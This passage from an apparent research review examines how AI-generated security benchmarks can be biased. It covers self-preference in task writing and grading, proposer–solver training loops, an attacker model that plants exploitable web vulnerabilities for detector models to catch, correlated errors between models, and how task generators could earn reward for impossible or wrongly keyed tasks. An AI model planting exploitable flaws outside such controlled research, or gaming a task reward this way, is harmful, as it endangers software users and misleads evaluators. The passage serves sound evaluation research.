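The texts were less varied than the prompts. Xu and colleagues compared the sequences of characters in different texts and found that each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. Some of the resemblance came from a malfunction in which the model got stuck repeating the same words. This happened in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's. When Gemini translated its own faulty texts, it removed the repetition somewhat more often than the other models did, which improved its score.

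All of these runs used a temperature of 0, at which a model nearly always chooses its most likely next word. That setting probably encourages repetition. Varying the instructions did not remove the bias in this study, but the study did not test the proposal's suggestion of varying the temperature.

The researchers next filtered each model's 200 texts, comparing the 50 that least resembled the model's other texts with the 50 most repetitive and 50 chosen at random. Measured with the independent metric, the bias was significantly smaller on the most varied texts than on the most repetitive ones for all three models. For Gemini, it was −0.170 compared with −0.240.

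Random selection is the fairer comparison, because nobody would deliberately build a benchmark from the most repetitive texts. Filtering discarded three quarters of the texts. When the models both wrote and judged, it reduced Gemini's bias from −0.342 under random selection to −0.250. Claude's bias barely changed, from −0.616 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's grew slightly, from −0.256 to −0.265.

Having the models write in a language they handle well helped more. When the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba, no bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. In a chatbot task, self-preference was mostly small for prompts in English and Korean and larger for prompts in Bemba and Aymara. If the same is true of code, a generator should produce varied tasks about overflows, which are common in its training data, and repetitive ones about rare classes of flaw. This is an analogy, since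 the study contains no code.

### What would remain in a security test

Wrong answer keys accounted for the largest part of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. A sound execution check should remove most of that effect. The mathematics keys had no such check, so the models could only compare judgments. The remaining risk is that an execution check accepts an incomplete repair or rejects a good one.

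Having a model review its own work is a weaker safeguard. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed code they had written that a theorem prover had proved vulnerable. They failed to recognise 19 of the 89 pieces of code as flawed. Other models might have missed as many, but the experiment did not test this.

An execution check does not control which topics a model chooses. In mathematics, this domain effect was only 0.025, but each model had to write a fixed number of questions for every branch of the subject. A model that was best at algebra could choose algebra topics that suited it, but could not fill the test with algebra. A generator that searches current software has no such quota, because it reports whatever it finds. The domain effect could therefore be much larger in security, but neither study measured it under those conditions.

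The effect of wording depends on how the generator gets its flaws. If it finds them in an existing program written by people, its style can affect only the task description. If it writes the whole program, as in *SecProbe*, its style also affects the names, structure and comments in the code. The generator could then have an advantage when it takes the test, even if the execution check is perfect.

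### Newer experiments with code and planted flaws

Of the 2026 studies, *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication with execution checks. It had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 write 1,800 tasks in which a model fills in missing code and hidden tests run the result. The study tested nine newer models and estimated whether a model was more likely to pass if its own family had written the task, after allowing for the model's ability, the programming language and the type of task. The difference was small and not statistically significant. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on all three sets of tasks, with a correlation of at least 0.91.

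Kumarappan and colleagues' finding agrees with that of von Arx and colleagues, who saw no systematic self-bias in web-application tasks that were also graded by execution. However, Kumarappan and colleagues had reduced the domain effect in advance. People derived the six task categories from records of how developers use code completion, gave each category the same number of tasks, and reviewed every task. The generators were also older than the models tested, so no model was tested on tasks it had written. The study is good evidence that family favouritism can be small under close human control, which an autonomous generator would not have.

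*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) likewise reports almost no family advantage in a benchmark where agents write reasoning tasks for other agents. None of the four model families came first on the test it wrote. That result alone proves little, because a model can gain from its own test and still lose to a stronger model.

An experiment that resembles planting vulnerabilities did show a clear effect. In *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes pairs of conversations based on the same document and plants a single flaw in one of them, such as an invented answer. The tested model must identify the better conversation, the turn that contains the flaw and the type of flaw. The generator's instructions determine the correct answer, and a separate model checks that the flaw is where it should be.

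GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 models when it wrote the pairs. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models kept almost the same order. The second set contained only 107 usable pairs and, unlike the first, had no human audit, so the exact size of these shifts is uncertain.

A preference for its own style would not have helped either model identify the flawed conversation, because the same model had written both conversations. Tang and colleagues do not establish the source of the advantage, but a model may have typical ways of making a given mistake and recognise them later. A generator that plants missing authorization checks could also do so in typical ways, and an execution check would confirm every flaw without revealing that they all look alike.

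Other benchmarks address the problem by argument. The test in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) uses web projects written by a single coding agent. Several models and human reviewers compile the list of bugs, and the paper argues that a model that misses a listed bug has a real weakness, whoever wrote the code. That is true of each bug, but a test made entirely of real bugs can still favour some models if most of the bugs are of kinds those models easily find.

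Bias can also enter through the scoring. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), models search open-source programs for inputs that cause crashes, so running the program confirms each find. However, the difficulty weights come from a panel of three Anthropic models. If bugs that those models struggle with count for more, the weights could penalise similar models. Keeping only the tasks that one agent fails could have the same effect. The benchmark's developers plan to use a wider panel.

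*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tests coding agents for insecure behaviour. Models that helped build the benchmark had a mean attack success rate of 60.1%, compared with 69.9% for the others. A lower rate is safer, so the builders did better on average. But the two groups also differ in strength, so the comparison doesn't settle whether building the benchmark helped them. Steinberg and Gal claim only that they detected no advantage with so few models.

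### Biases that all the models share

Self-bias is only one form of circularity. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn about biases that a generator shares with the agent it tests, and the two may come from different companies. Suppose every model solves 60% of real flaws but 80% of the flaws in a generated test, because the generator misses the same difficult flaws as they do. The ratio of each model's score to the reference models' score is 1 on both tests, so its self-bias is zero. The ranking measure in the translation study has the same limitation, since it also compares models only with each other. Correlation with a human-written benchmark would not reveal the problem either, because it can be perfect even if every score is 20 points too high.

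The models could therefore share a large bias even though *DevBench* found no self-bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports this kind of bias in judging, where the models favour one another's text about as much as their own.

An experiment could measure both self-bias and shared bias by having several agents search the same programs and build separate tests. Every agent would then take all of these tests, plus one based on flaws that human auditors found in the same programs. An agent that does unusually well only on its own test has a self-bias. If all the agents do better on every generated test than on the audit-based one, they may share a bias, or the generated tasks may simply be easier. Comparing results within each vulnerability class would help distinguish these explanations, if the auditors found enough flaws in the classes that the agents overlooked.

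## Experiments in which task makers and solvers adapt to each other

Several experiments have tried co-evolution, first with people making the tasks and later with models. They use the tasks mainly to train the solver, so they succeed if the solver improves, even if the scores along the way mean little. A benchmark made this way must also produce trustworthy scores.

### People as task makers

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a web platform for the kind of dynamic benchmark that Shirali and colleagues analysed. People try to write examples that a current language model gets wrong, and other people check that each example has a clear right answer.

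The platform began with four tasks, and in each, between 33% and 44% of the examples people wrote caused verified model errors. The hate speech detection task showed co-evolution over four rounds, as the examples became harder for the models and models from later rounds had the highest accuracy on every round's examples. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests that did not come from these rounds.

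Kiela and colleagues warned that such progress could be cyclical and recommended testing every model on the examples from every round and on any good fixed test. They also warned that the examples might fit the weaknesses of the one model people were trying to fool, and suggested using several models as targets.

Most earlier projects had run for only a few rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20. They kept the work manageable by using only ten paragraphs of text. Paid workers wrote sentences about a paragraph, and a model had to decide whether each sentence followed from it. The researchers compared three conditions, each with 550 new sentences per round:

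- Workers wrote sentences without seeing a model.
- Workers tried to fool a model that never changed.
- Workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the sentences so far.

Over the rounds, workers fooled the updated model less often but fooled the unchanged model about as often as before. This suggests that the updated model had improved, not that workers had run out of ideas. But the model could have learned only the tricks that these workers favoured. To check this, eight researchers wrote 1,000 test sentences without trying them on a model, and later dropped 21 whose answers were unclear.

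After four rounds, the sentences written without a model still gave the best results on this test. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third set did best, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than the model trained on the first. People scored 93.2%. The sentences in the third set also grew more complex from round to round, which did not happen in the other two.

However, the improvement on the ten paragraphs did not carry over to two other language tests, HANS and MNLI, where the models from all three conditions did about as well as the starting model. Wallace and colleagues also trained a newer model on each set of sentences. It reached 83.1%, 84.6% and 85.8%, in the order of the list above. The third set was still the best, but its lead over the second was smaller than for the original model, which suggests that part of the benefit was specific to the model the workers had been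 trying to fool.

### Rewarding a model for its tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model alternately as proposer and solver of small Python tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. The proposer writes the program and the input, and a Python interpreter runs them to produce the output, so the answer key doesn't depend on the model's own answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different results when run twice.

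If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer's reward favours difficult tasks but is zero for a task that the solver never solves. Without that exception, impossible tasks would receive the highest reward. For example, the proposer could write a program that irreversibly scrambles a long secret number, then require the solver to find the number. The interpreter would accept this task because the program runs correctly. A generator of security tasks could do the same by hiding a flaw behind a password that nobody can guess. Tasks with wrong answer keys would also get the full reward, because correct answers would be marked wrong.

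The exception also removes the reward for tasks that are solvable but too hard for the current solver. This matters little in training, because a solver that always fails a task gets no useful feedback from it. In a benchmark, such tasks would be worth keeping for stronger agents, and the generator's own proof of concept and patch could show that they are solvable. *SWE-growth* (2026), a system that plants software bugs for a student agent to repair, also has a fixed teacher agent attempt each repair, which shows that a task the student fails is solvable if the teacher succeeds.

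When the solver was a coding model with 7 billion parameters, training it on its own tasks raised its average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on code benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks. The training included none of the benchmarks' tasks.

### When the solver supplies the answer key

R-Zero also pairs a proposer with a solver but has a weaker check on its answers. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero learns from the answers that win a majority vote. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, rewards the proposer for tasks that leave the solver uncertain, as measured from eight of its answers. An impossible task could earn a high reward under this rule if the solver's guesses disagree.

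A proposer that seeks out questions the solver is uncertain about works badly with answer keys set by majority vote, because the vote is least reliable on those questions. In a hypothetical example, each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the majority of nine attempts becomes the key. If the solver is right 80% of the time, 98% of the keys are correct. At 60%, only 73% are correct, and at 50%, half are wrong. The vote does better when the wrong answers differ from each other, but such a proposer still tends to lower the quality of the keys. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) also takes its answer keys from the solver.

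In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the solver receives a new batch of questions every ten training steps, and its reward drops sharply each time. The paper attributes the drop to harder questions. Wrong answer keys, or questions that are unfamiliar but no harder, would also lower the reward, so the drop alone doesn't establish that difficulty has risen.

Tests made outside such a loop are a better measure of how long it can keep improving its solver. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a self-training system for models that read images, average accuracy on existing benchmarks was still rising after five rounds. This result is compatible with the theory of Shirali and colleagues, which shows only that progress can stall after three rounds in an unlucky case.

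### Drifting towards easy tasks

An interpreter keeps the answer keys correct but doesn't stop the tasks from becoming trivial. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) reran Absolute Zero for 200 training steps and recorded how the tasks changed. The model learned to write valid tasks and to solve nearly all of them, but its programs became shorter and structurally simpler, with fewer variables and branches. By step 100, some programs only multiplied a number by three.

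The researchers then gave the two roles to separate models, training four teachers to propose tasks and four students to solve them. To save memory, all eight share one unchanging base model, and each has its own small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter. Each teacher's reward depends on how often its paired student fails. Every ten steps, altered or combined copies of the best teachers and students replace the weakest quarter of each group.

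With this arrangement, the programs became more complex on all four measures, and the tasks kept covering new combinations of features. The students' success rate rose and fell as teachers and students took turns in the lead. The rate could also swing this way if both sides were cycling without making progress, so the results on outside tests matter more.

| Outside test | Single model | Average of the eight models |
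|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (code) | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.3% | 27.0% |
| Average of the mathematics tests | 34.1% | 38.2% |

The single model had the higher success rate on its own tasks but scored lower on every outside test, so comparing the two systems by their success in training would have favored the wrong one.

The teachers' reward formula is nearly the same as the single model's, so the formula alone cannot explain the drift. Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute the drift to using one network both to propose the tasks and to determine how difficult they seemed. Even one teacher with one student avoided the collapse and beat the single model on most tests, so separating the roles seems to matter more than having many models.

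The rerun trained only an adapter, which may partly explain the drift. In the original experiment, Zhao and colleagues reported 83.5% on HumanEval+ and 31.7% on LiveCodeBench for a model of the same size. Both scores are higher than the eight models' averages, though the test settings may differ slightly. They also found that their model kept improving beyond 200 steps on tests similar to its training tasks. The comparison in the table is fairer to the idea of separate roles, though the eight models together received eight times as much training as the single one.

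### Planting bugs and repairing them

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to real software projects. A single model with 32 billion parameters both plants bugs and repairs them. It starts with a project that is ready to run, but has no list of bugs or instructions for running the tests.

As planter, the model works out how to run the tests, damages the code and then weakens the tests so that they no longer detect the damage. In the photo viewer, it might delete the code that displays long captions, along with the test for them. Scripts run the original tests on the code before and after the damage. They also restore each changed file on its own and check that at least one failing test then passes, so every changed file has to contribute to the bug.

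The model acting as solver sees the tests that the planter removed or weakened and has to make them pass again. If a repair fails, the system can create a new bug that combines the original damage with the failed repair. This process resembles the way mistakes accumulate in a growing codebase, but also a dynamic benchmark that collects the previous model's errors.

The planter receives −1 point for a bug that fails the checks, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, and 1 − 1.8s for any other valid bug, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. The table compares this rule with the one in Absolute Zero, assuming eight attempts per task.

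| Successful attempts out of eight | Proposer's reward in Zhao and colleagues | Planter's reward in Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems described in ordinary language. It also stayed ahead of a version trained on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests written by people. SWE-Bench Pro has since needed a revision because some tasks were faulty, but both models faced the same faulty tasks.

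When Wei and colleagues rewarded the planter only for valid bugs and ignored the solver's results, the trained model did almost as well, so these gains do not show that the planter learned to aim for the right difficulty. The researchers suggest that the planter can learn little about what makes a bug difficult from a single noisy success rate. The solver's progress still affected the planter, because both roles use the same weights.

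A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than one that also kept planting new bugs. The fresh bugs may explain the difference, but so may the practice at planting them, which requires understanding the project and its tests. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

The instructions given to the bug-planting model had a clearer effect on variety. When Wei and colleagues only asked for a bug, the model mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a starting value to 1 instead of 0. Training went better when they asked it to remove substantial pieces of code, and best when it also reversed past changes from the project's history. In that version, some of the variety came from real developers and the rest from the researchers' instructions.

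### An attacker and a detector

Pahwa and colleagues trained models for security in a similar loop. Attacker models write changes to a real web application, some safe and some with a vulnerability of a known class. Detector models review the changes and decide which are vulnerable. A change earns the attacker a reward only if the program builds, passes its tests and performs the assigned development task. For a vulnerable change, a prepared exploit must also work in an isolated copy of the application. The detectors' answers are therefore checked against the results of running the code.

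Four models play each role, and each side trains while the other is held fixed. The researchers then tested the best detector on the application used in training and on four unseen applications in other programming languages. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable changes the detector flags and the share of safe changes it accepts, so guessing scores 50%.

| How the detector learned | Application used in training | Unseen applications |
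|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Training on known vulnerabilities | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Attacker stays unchanged throughout | not reported | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one detector adapt | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four detectors combined, without co-evolution | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| Four attackers and four detectors adapt | 87.0% | 64.8% |

A detector that faced an adapting group of attackers scored 4 points higher on unseen applications than one that faced an unchanging attacker. This is the most direct evidence that co-evolution can help in security. A single adapting pair gained less and did slightly worse than four detectors that had not co-evolved, so some of the benefit may come from using several models. The full system still scored 2.6 points higher than those four detectors, even with only one of its models deployed.

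The system needs a mechanism to keep its models different. Every 50 rounds, it replaces the weakest model on a side, using a measure of strength that includes difference from the other models. Without this mechanism, the attackers' strategies covered 3.2 of six dimensions instead of 5.4, and the detector scored 1.2 points lower. This supports the warning that a loop can narrow the range of its own tasks, although the effect on accuracy was modest.

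Scores from within the training loop were again a poor measure of progress. Both sides improved, yet the rate at which attackers evaded the current detectors stayed at about 14%, with no significant trend. When the researchers tested the detectors against the original attackers, balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 89% over training. The attackers also became better at evading the original detectors. A rising training reward for the detector doesn't prove that both sides are improving either, because it keeps rising if the attackers stop improving.

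Testing the detector against old opponents does not measure how well it handles other software. Claude Opus 4.8, with fixed weights but a growing library of skills, scored 71.2% on the training application and 60.4% on unseen ones. The trained detector led it by 15.8 points on the training application but by only 4.4 on the unseen ones. A benchmark made only from the training application would therefore have made the lead look more than three times as large as it was on unseen software.

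Pahwa and colleagues also tested a separate, larger detector on VulnGym, a benchmark of vulnerabilities that people had reported in real projects. The detector had to find where an attack enters the program, the operation it reaches and the path between them. It found 23 of 172 reported vulnerabilities. The same model found 7 without the training and 10 after training on known vulnerabilities. On the hardest 31 cases, the detector found 1, while the best published agent found 7. The training improved the model, but its high accuracy in the loop did not carry over to finding difficult vulnerabilities in whole projects.

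The researchers chose the vulnerability classes beforehand, prepared an exploit for each and gave the attackers places where it could work. The attackers could change how a known weakness appeared but could not add new classes. When the researchers themselves added six applications and five vulnerability classes, accuracy on the unseen applications rose from 64.8% to 67.6%. Most of that gain came from broken authorization checks, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 69.0%.

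## Measurements of how far different models find different things

To teach their detector about more kinds of flaw, Pahwa and colleagues chose the new vulnerability classes themselves. The proposal for generative benchmarks instead relies on generators that differ in model, training data, tools and temperature. This works only if those differences lead the generators to different flaws.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

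N-version programming, a software engineering method that long predates language models, relies on a similar idea. Several people write the same program separately, and the finished versions vote on each result. The method assumes that the programmers' mistakes are independent. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

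Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

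About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Programs from the two universities shared faults with each other, so having different teachers and classmates had not prevented programmers from making the same mistakes.

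Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the mistakes unique to one program and leaves the shared ones. The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. If some flaws are hard for everyone to find, adding another generator won't help much in finding them, however different it is.

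### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Unlike simpler measures, this doesn't make two accurate models look alike just because both are usually right.

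In one collection, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

In the smaller collection, two models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. In the same regression, agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of this increase may come from faulty questions, since two good models that both answer correctly when the answer key is wrong would count as sharing an error.

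Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ could be applied to generators as follows. Suppose two generators each find 80 of 100 known flaws. If they were independent, they would both find the same 64 flaws and both miss the same 4, so they would agree on 68% of the flaws. If they instead both find the same 72 and both miss the same 12, they agree on 84%. Then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and the number of flaws that both miss is three times what it would be if they were independent. The researchers' version also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

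The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes became. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. This is a concern for the proposal, which makes the best agents the next generators, because those agents may also be the ones whose mistakes are most alike.

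Similarity may also reduce what agents learn from each other's tasks. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, using 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more when the two models had differed more before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

Both studies used models that are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers will be lucky guesses because the questions were multiple choice. An execution check could often do better than a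 majority vote, but not when every model overlooks the same flaw.

None of these studies isolates the effect of training data. Kim and colleagues compared models by company, architecture, size and accuracy. These are rough substitutes for training data, because different companies can train on much of the same public code and a company can train its own models on different material.

### Overlap between the flaws that models find

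The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, is the number of items that two generators both found divided by the number that at least one of them found. It is 0 if they found none of the same items and 1 if they found exactly the same ones.

Pahwa and colleagues used this index to check whether their planted flaws depended on one company's model. Claude Opus 4.8 had proposed places in six web applications for flaws such as missing authorization checks, and working exploits confirmed 78 of them. Qwen3.5-27B, a model with openly available weights, then did the same job, and exploits confirmed 61. The two sets shared 52 of the 87 distinct places, so the index is 52 / 87 ≈ 0.60.

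If two equally large sets have an index J, each shares 2J / (1 + J) of its items with the other, so an index of 0.60 means they share 75%, more than the index suggests. These sets differ in size, so the weaker model's set shared 85% of its places and the stronger model's 67%. A detector trained on the weaker model's places was only 0.6 points less accurate on unseen applications. However, both models had instructions to look for the same five classes, which probably made their choices more alike.

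Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have not caught, and the same calculation works for flaws. If the two models had searched independently and every place were equally easy to find, the total would be 78 × 61 / 52 ≈ 92, with only about five places missing from both sets. But if the models tend to find the same places, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low. A class of flaw that neither model ever finds does not affect the estimate. A large overlap can therefore mean either that the models have found nearly all the flaws or that they miss the same ones.

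Repeated runs of a single model also differ. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software, running each twice on a production program whose flaws were not yet public. The Jaccard index between the two runs ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the model. The 0.60 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5-27B falls inside this range. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but an overlap of 0.60 is weak evidence that two models search differently. Operators who add a second model should compare its findings with those from a second run of the first.

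Using more models helped in this study. Together, the combinations found 265 confirmed flaws, while the best pair of runs covered 60.4% of them. About 38 of the flaws (14.3%) turned up in only one model's runs. Another model might find some of these on a third or fourth run. The total of 265 excludes any flaws that every model missed.

The evidence from other security tasks is mixed. In *SWE-Test* (2026), five models searched for bugs for up to 12 hours per program and confirmed 13 different ones. The models' individual totals add up to 18, so at least eight of the bugs were found by only one model. *ExploitGym* (2026) measures whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Together, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited 57 of the 61 targets that the other models combined had exploited. Weaker models may therefore add more when they search for flaws than when they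 exploit them, although 13 bugs are too few to be sure.

### What all the models miss

To find blind spots that models share, researchers need a list of flaws that does not come from those models. For *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 265 vulnerabilities from the public records of nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and traced each one to the code change that introduced it. Eight models then reviewed these changes with no hint about the flaw and had to explain what was wrong.

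The four best models each found about three quarters of the 265 flaws. If their misses were independent, all four would miss only about one flaw (265 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 1), and the other four models might well find it. But all eight models missed 23. As in the radar experiment, some flaws may be harder for everyone to find. Whatever the reason, these eight models would have produced no benchmark tasks from those 23 flaws.

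Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the eight models and also judged all the explanations. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts, but both come from Anthropic, so they could share a bias.

In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong mechanism. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Seven models searched 12 parts of Windows, and the best found 116 bugs, compared with 4 for the weakest. According to its records, each model had inspected between 40% and 71% of the flawed functions it never reported. The number of functions a model inspected had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found (−0.04). Sending generators to different parts of a program may therefore add less variety than using generators that recognise different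 kinds of mistake.

*PROBE* (2026), which covers bugs in general and not only vulnerabilities, provides the clearest evidence of a shared bias. For each type of bug, it compares how much two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlap with each other and how much they overlap with the bugs that maintainers fixed. The overlap between runs was 6.3 times as large for the median type and at least 2.9 times as large for every type.

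Other models tended to find the same bugs as Luna. They found one of the maintainers' bugs 5% of the time if Luna found it in none of its nine runs, and 87% of the time if Luna found it in all nine. If each model's finds were a random selection within each type of bug, the rate would stay between 12% and 17% however often Luna found the bug. This comparison is close to a direct measurement of the covariance between a generator and a tested agent, which is strongly positive. The covariance also holds within types of bug, so giving each vulnerability class an equal share of the tasks would not remove it.

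### The same model with different tools

Changing the tools around a model can greatly change how many flaws it finds. Yang and colleagues tested two sets of security tools, keeping the model fixed in each comparison. With OpenAI's Codex Security, the share of flaws found fell by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the agent more often reported nothing. With Anthropic's Defending Code tools, it rose by 7.7 points on the tasks they completed, at a higher cost. Pahwa and colleagues note that GLM-5.2 found 6.45% of the hardest vulnerabilities in VulnGym with the OpenHands framework and 12.90% with Claude Code.

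Extra guidance may be least useful to the models most likely to become generators. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal prompt with detailed instructions plus a map of which functions call each other. They scored each flaw found from 2 to 5 points by severity. With the instructions and map, the total score rose by 86% for the small model Gemma-4-31B, 36% for GLM-5.1 and 20% for Composer-2.5, but only 2% for GPT-5.5, which is within the normal variation between runs. Because the prompt and the map changed together, these figures do not show how much each contributed.

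A higher score, however, doesn't show that the agent has found different kinds of flaw. *CyberGym* ran four agent frameworks with the same model, GPT-4.1, and found that they had similar success rates but solved largely different tasks. Some of that difference would probably also appear between repeated runs of one framework. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), four frameworks together solved 17 of 33 challenges, only two more than the best one solved alone.

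Tools that don't rely on a language model's judgment are more promising. For one of their applications, Pahwa and colleagues used three methods to find places to plant flaws: simple text patterns that match dangerous function calls, proposals from Claude Opus 4.8, and records of earlier planted flaws. They confirmed 60 places in total with exploits.

| How the researchers found the place | Confirmed places | Found in no other way |
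|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 38 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 16 |
| Earlier records | 24 | 2 |

The patterns are much simpler than the model, but they found nine places that it had missed. However, they can't find a missing authorization check, because there is no dangerous call to match. When the researchers trained a detector on only the places the patterns found, its accuracy on that class fell from 61.7% to 59.7%.

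Fuzzers and models also seem to complement each other. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) notes that fuzzers for JavaScript engines still struggle with logic bugs, because finding them requires an understanding of what the code should do. Galea Curmi and Wilde cite a memory error in SQLite that extensive fuzzing had missed. Google found it by giving a model a debugger and other tools. Such cases show that each method can find flaws the other misses, but not how often. Fuzzers add variety mainly when used alongside other methods, since relying on them narrowed the range of flaws in CyberForge.

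### Raising the temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a probability. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a generator is about to name the type of flaw it will look for, and the options are an overflow at 95% and a missing authorization check at 5%. At temperature 2, the probabilities become

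√0.95 / (√0.95 + √0.05) ≈ 81% for the overflow, and about 19% for the authorization check

Raising the temperature further brings the two closer to 50% each but never reverses their order. A higher temperature can make a generator produce its less likely outputs more often, but it cannot make rare classes more likely than common ones.

The change also applies to every other token, including those in the proof of concept. In an invented example, the generator must get 50 tokens of code right. At temperature 1, it has a 99% chance of choosing each token correctly and a 1% chance of choosing the single wrong alternative.

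| Chance that the generator | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the authorization check | 5% | 19% |
| writes all 50 tokens correctly | 61% | 0.8% |
| does both | 3% | 0.16% |

The unusual idea comes up almost four times as often, but valid tasks based on it become about 20 times rarer. The loss would be smaller for real agents, which can correct their code after running it. Operators could also use a high temperature to list ideas and a low one to write the code, if the model's provider lets them change the setting. Or they could leave the temperature at 1 and run the generator more times. In 20 runs, it would have a 64% chance of choosing the authorization check at least once.

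Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which a language model wrote code that varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the temperature, other sampling settings or the prompt did not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues prompted for varied texts, but this did not prevent self-bias either.

In Pahwa and colleagues' experiment, all the attackers began as copies of one model, as did all the detectors, so at first they differed only through random choices while writing. Training and selection then reinforced those differences. The correlation between two models' rewards on the same tasks started near 1 and fell to 0.60 for separately trained models, compared with 0.78 for repeated attempts by a single model. When the researchers stopped favouring models that differed from the others, the correlation between models rose to 0.86.

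### What a claim of diversity should report

Listing the five models and three sets of tools used to build a benchmark does not show how varied its tasks are. Its operators should report how many flaws each generator found in each vulnerability class, including zeros. They should also report how much the findings of each pair of generators overlap, alongside the overlap between two runs of the same generator.

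Neither figure can show a flaw that every generator misses, so the operators should also report which flaws on an outside list no generator found. Yang and colleagues' eight models together missed 23 of 265 flaws, or 8.7%. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports that its system, which combines language models with fuzzing, found 36 of 40 known vulnerabilities, including 9 of the 12 hardest.

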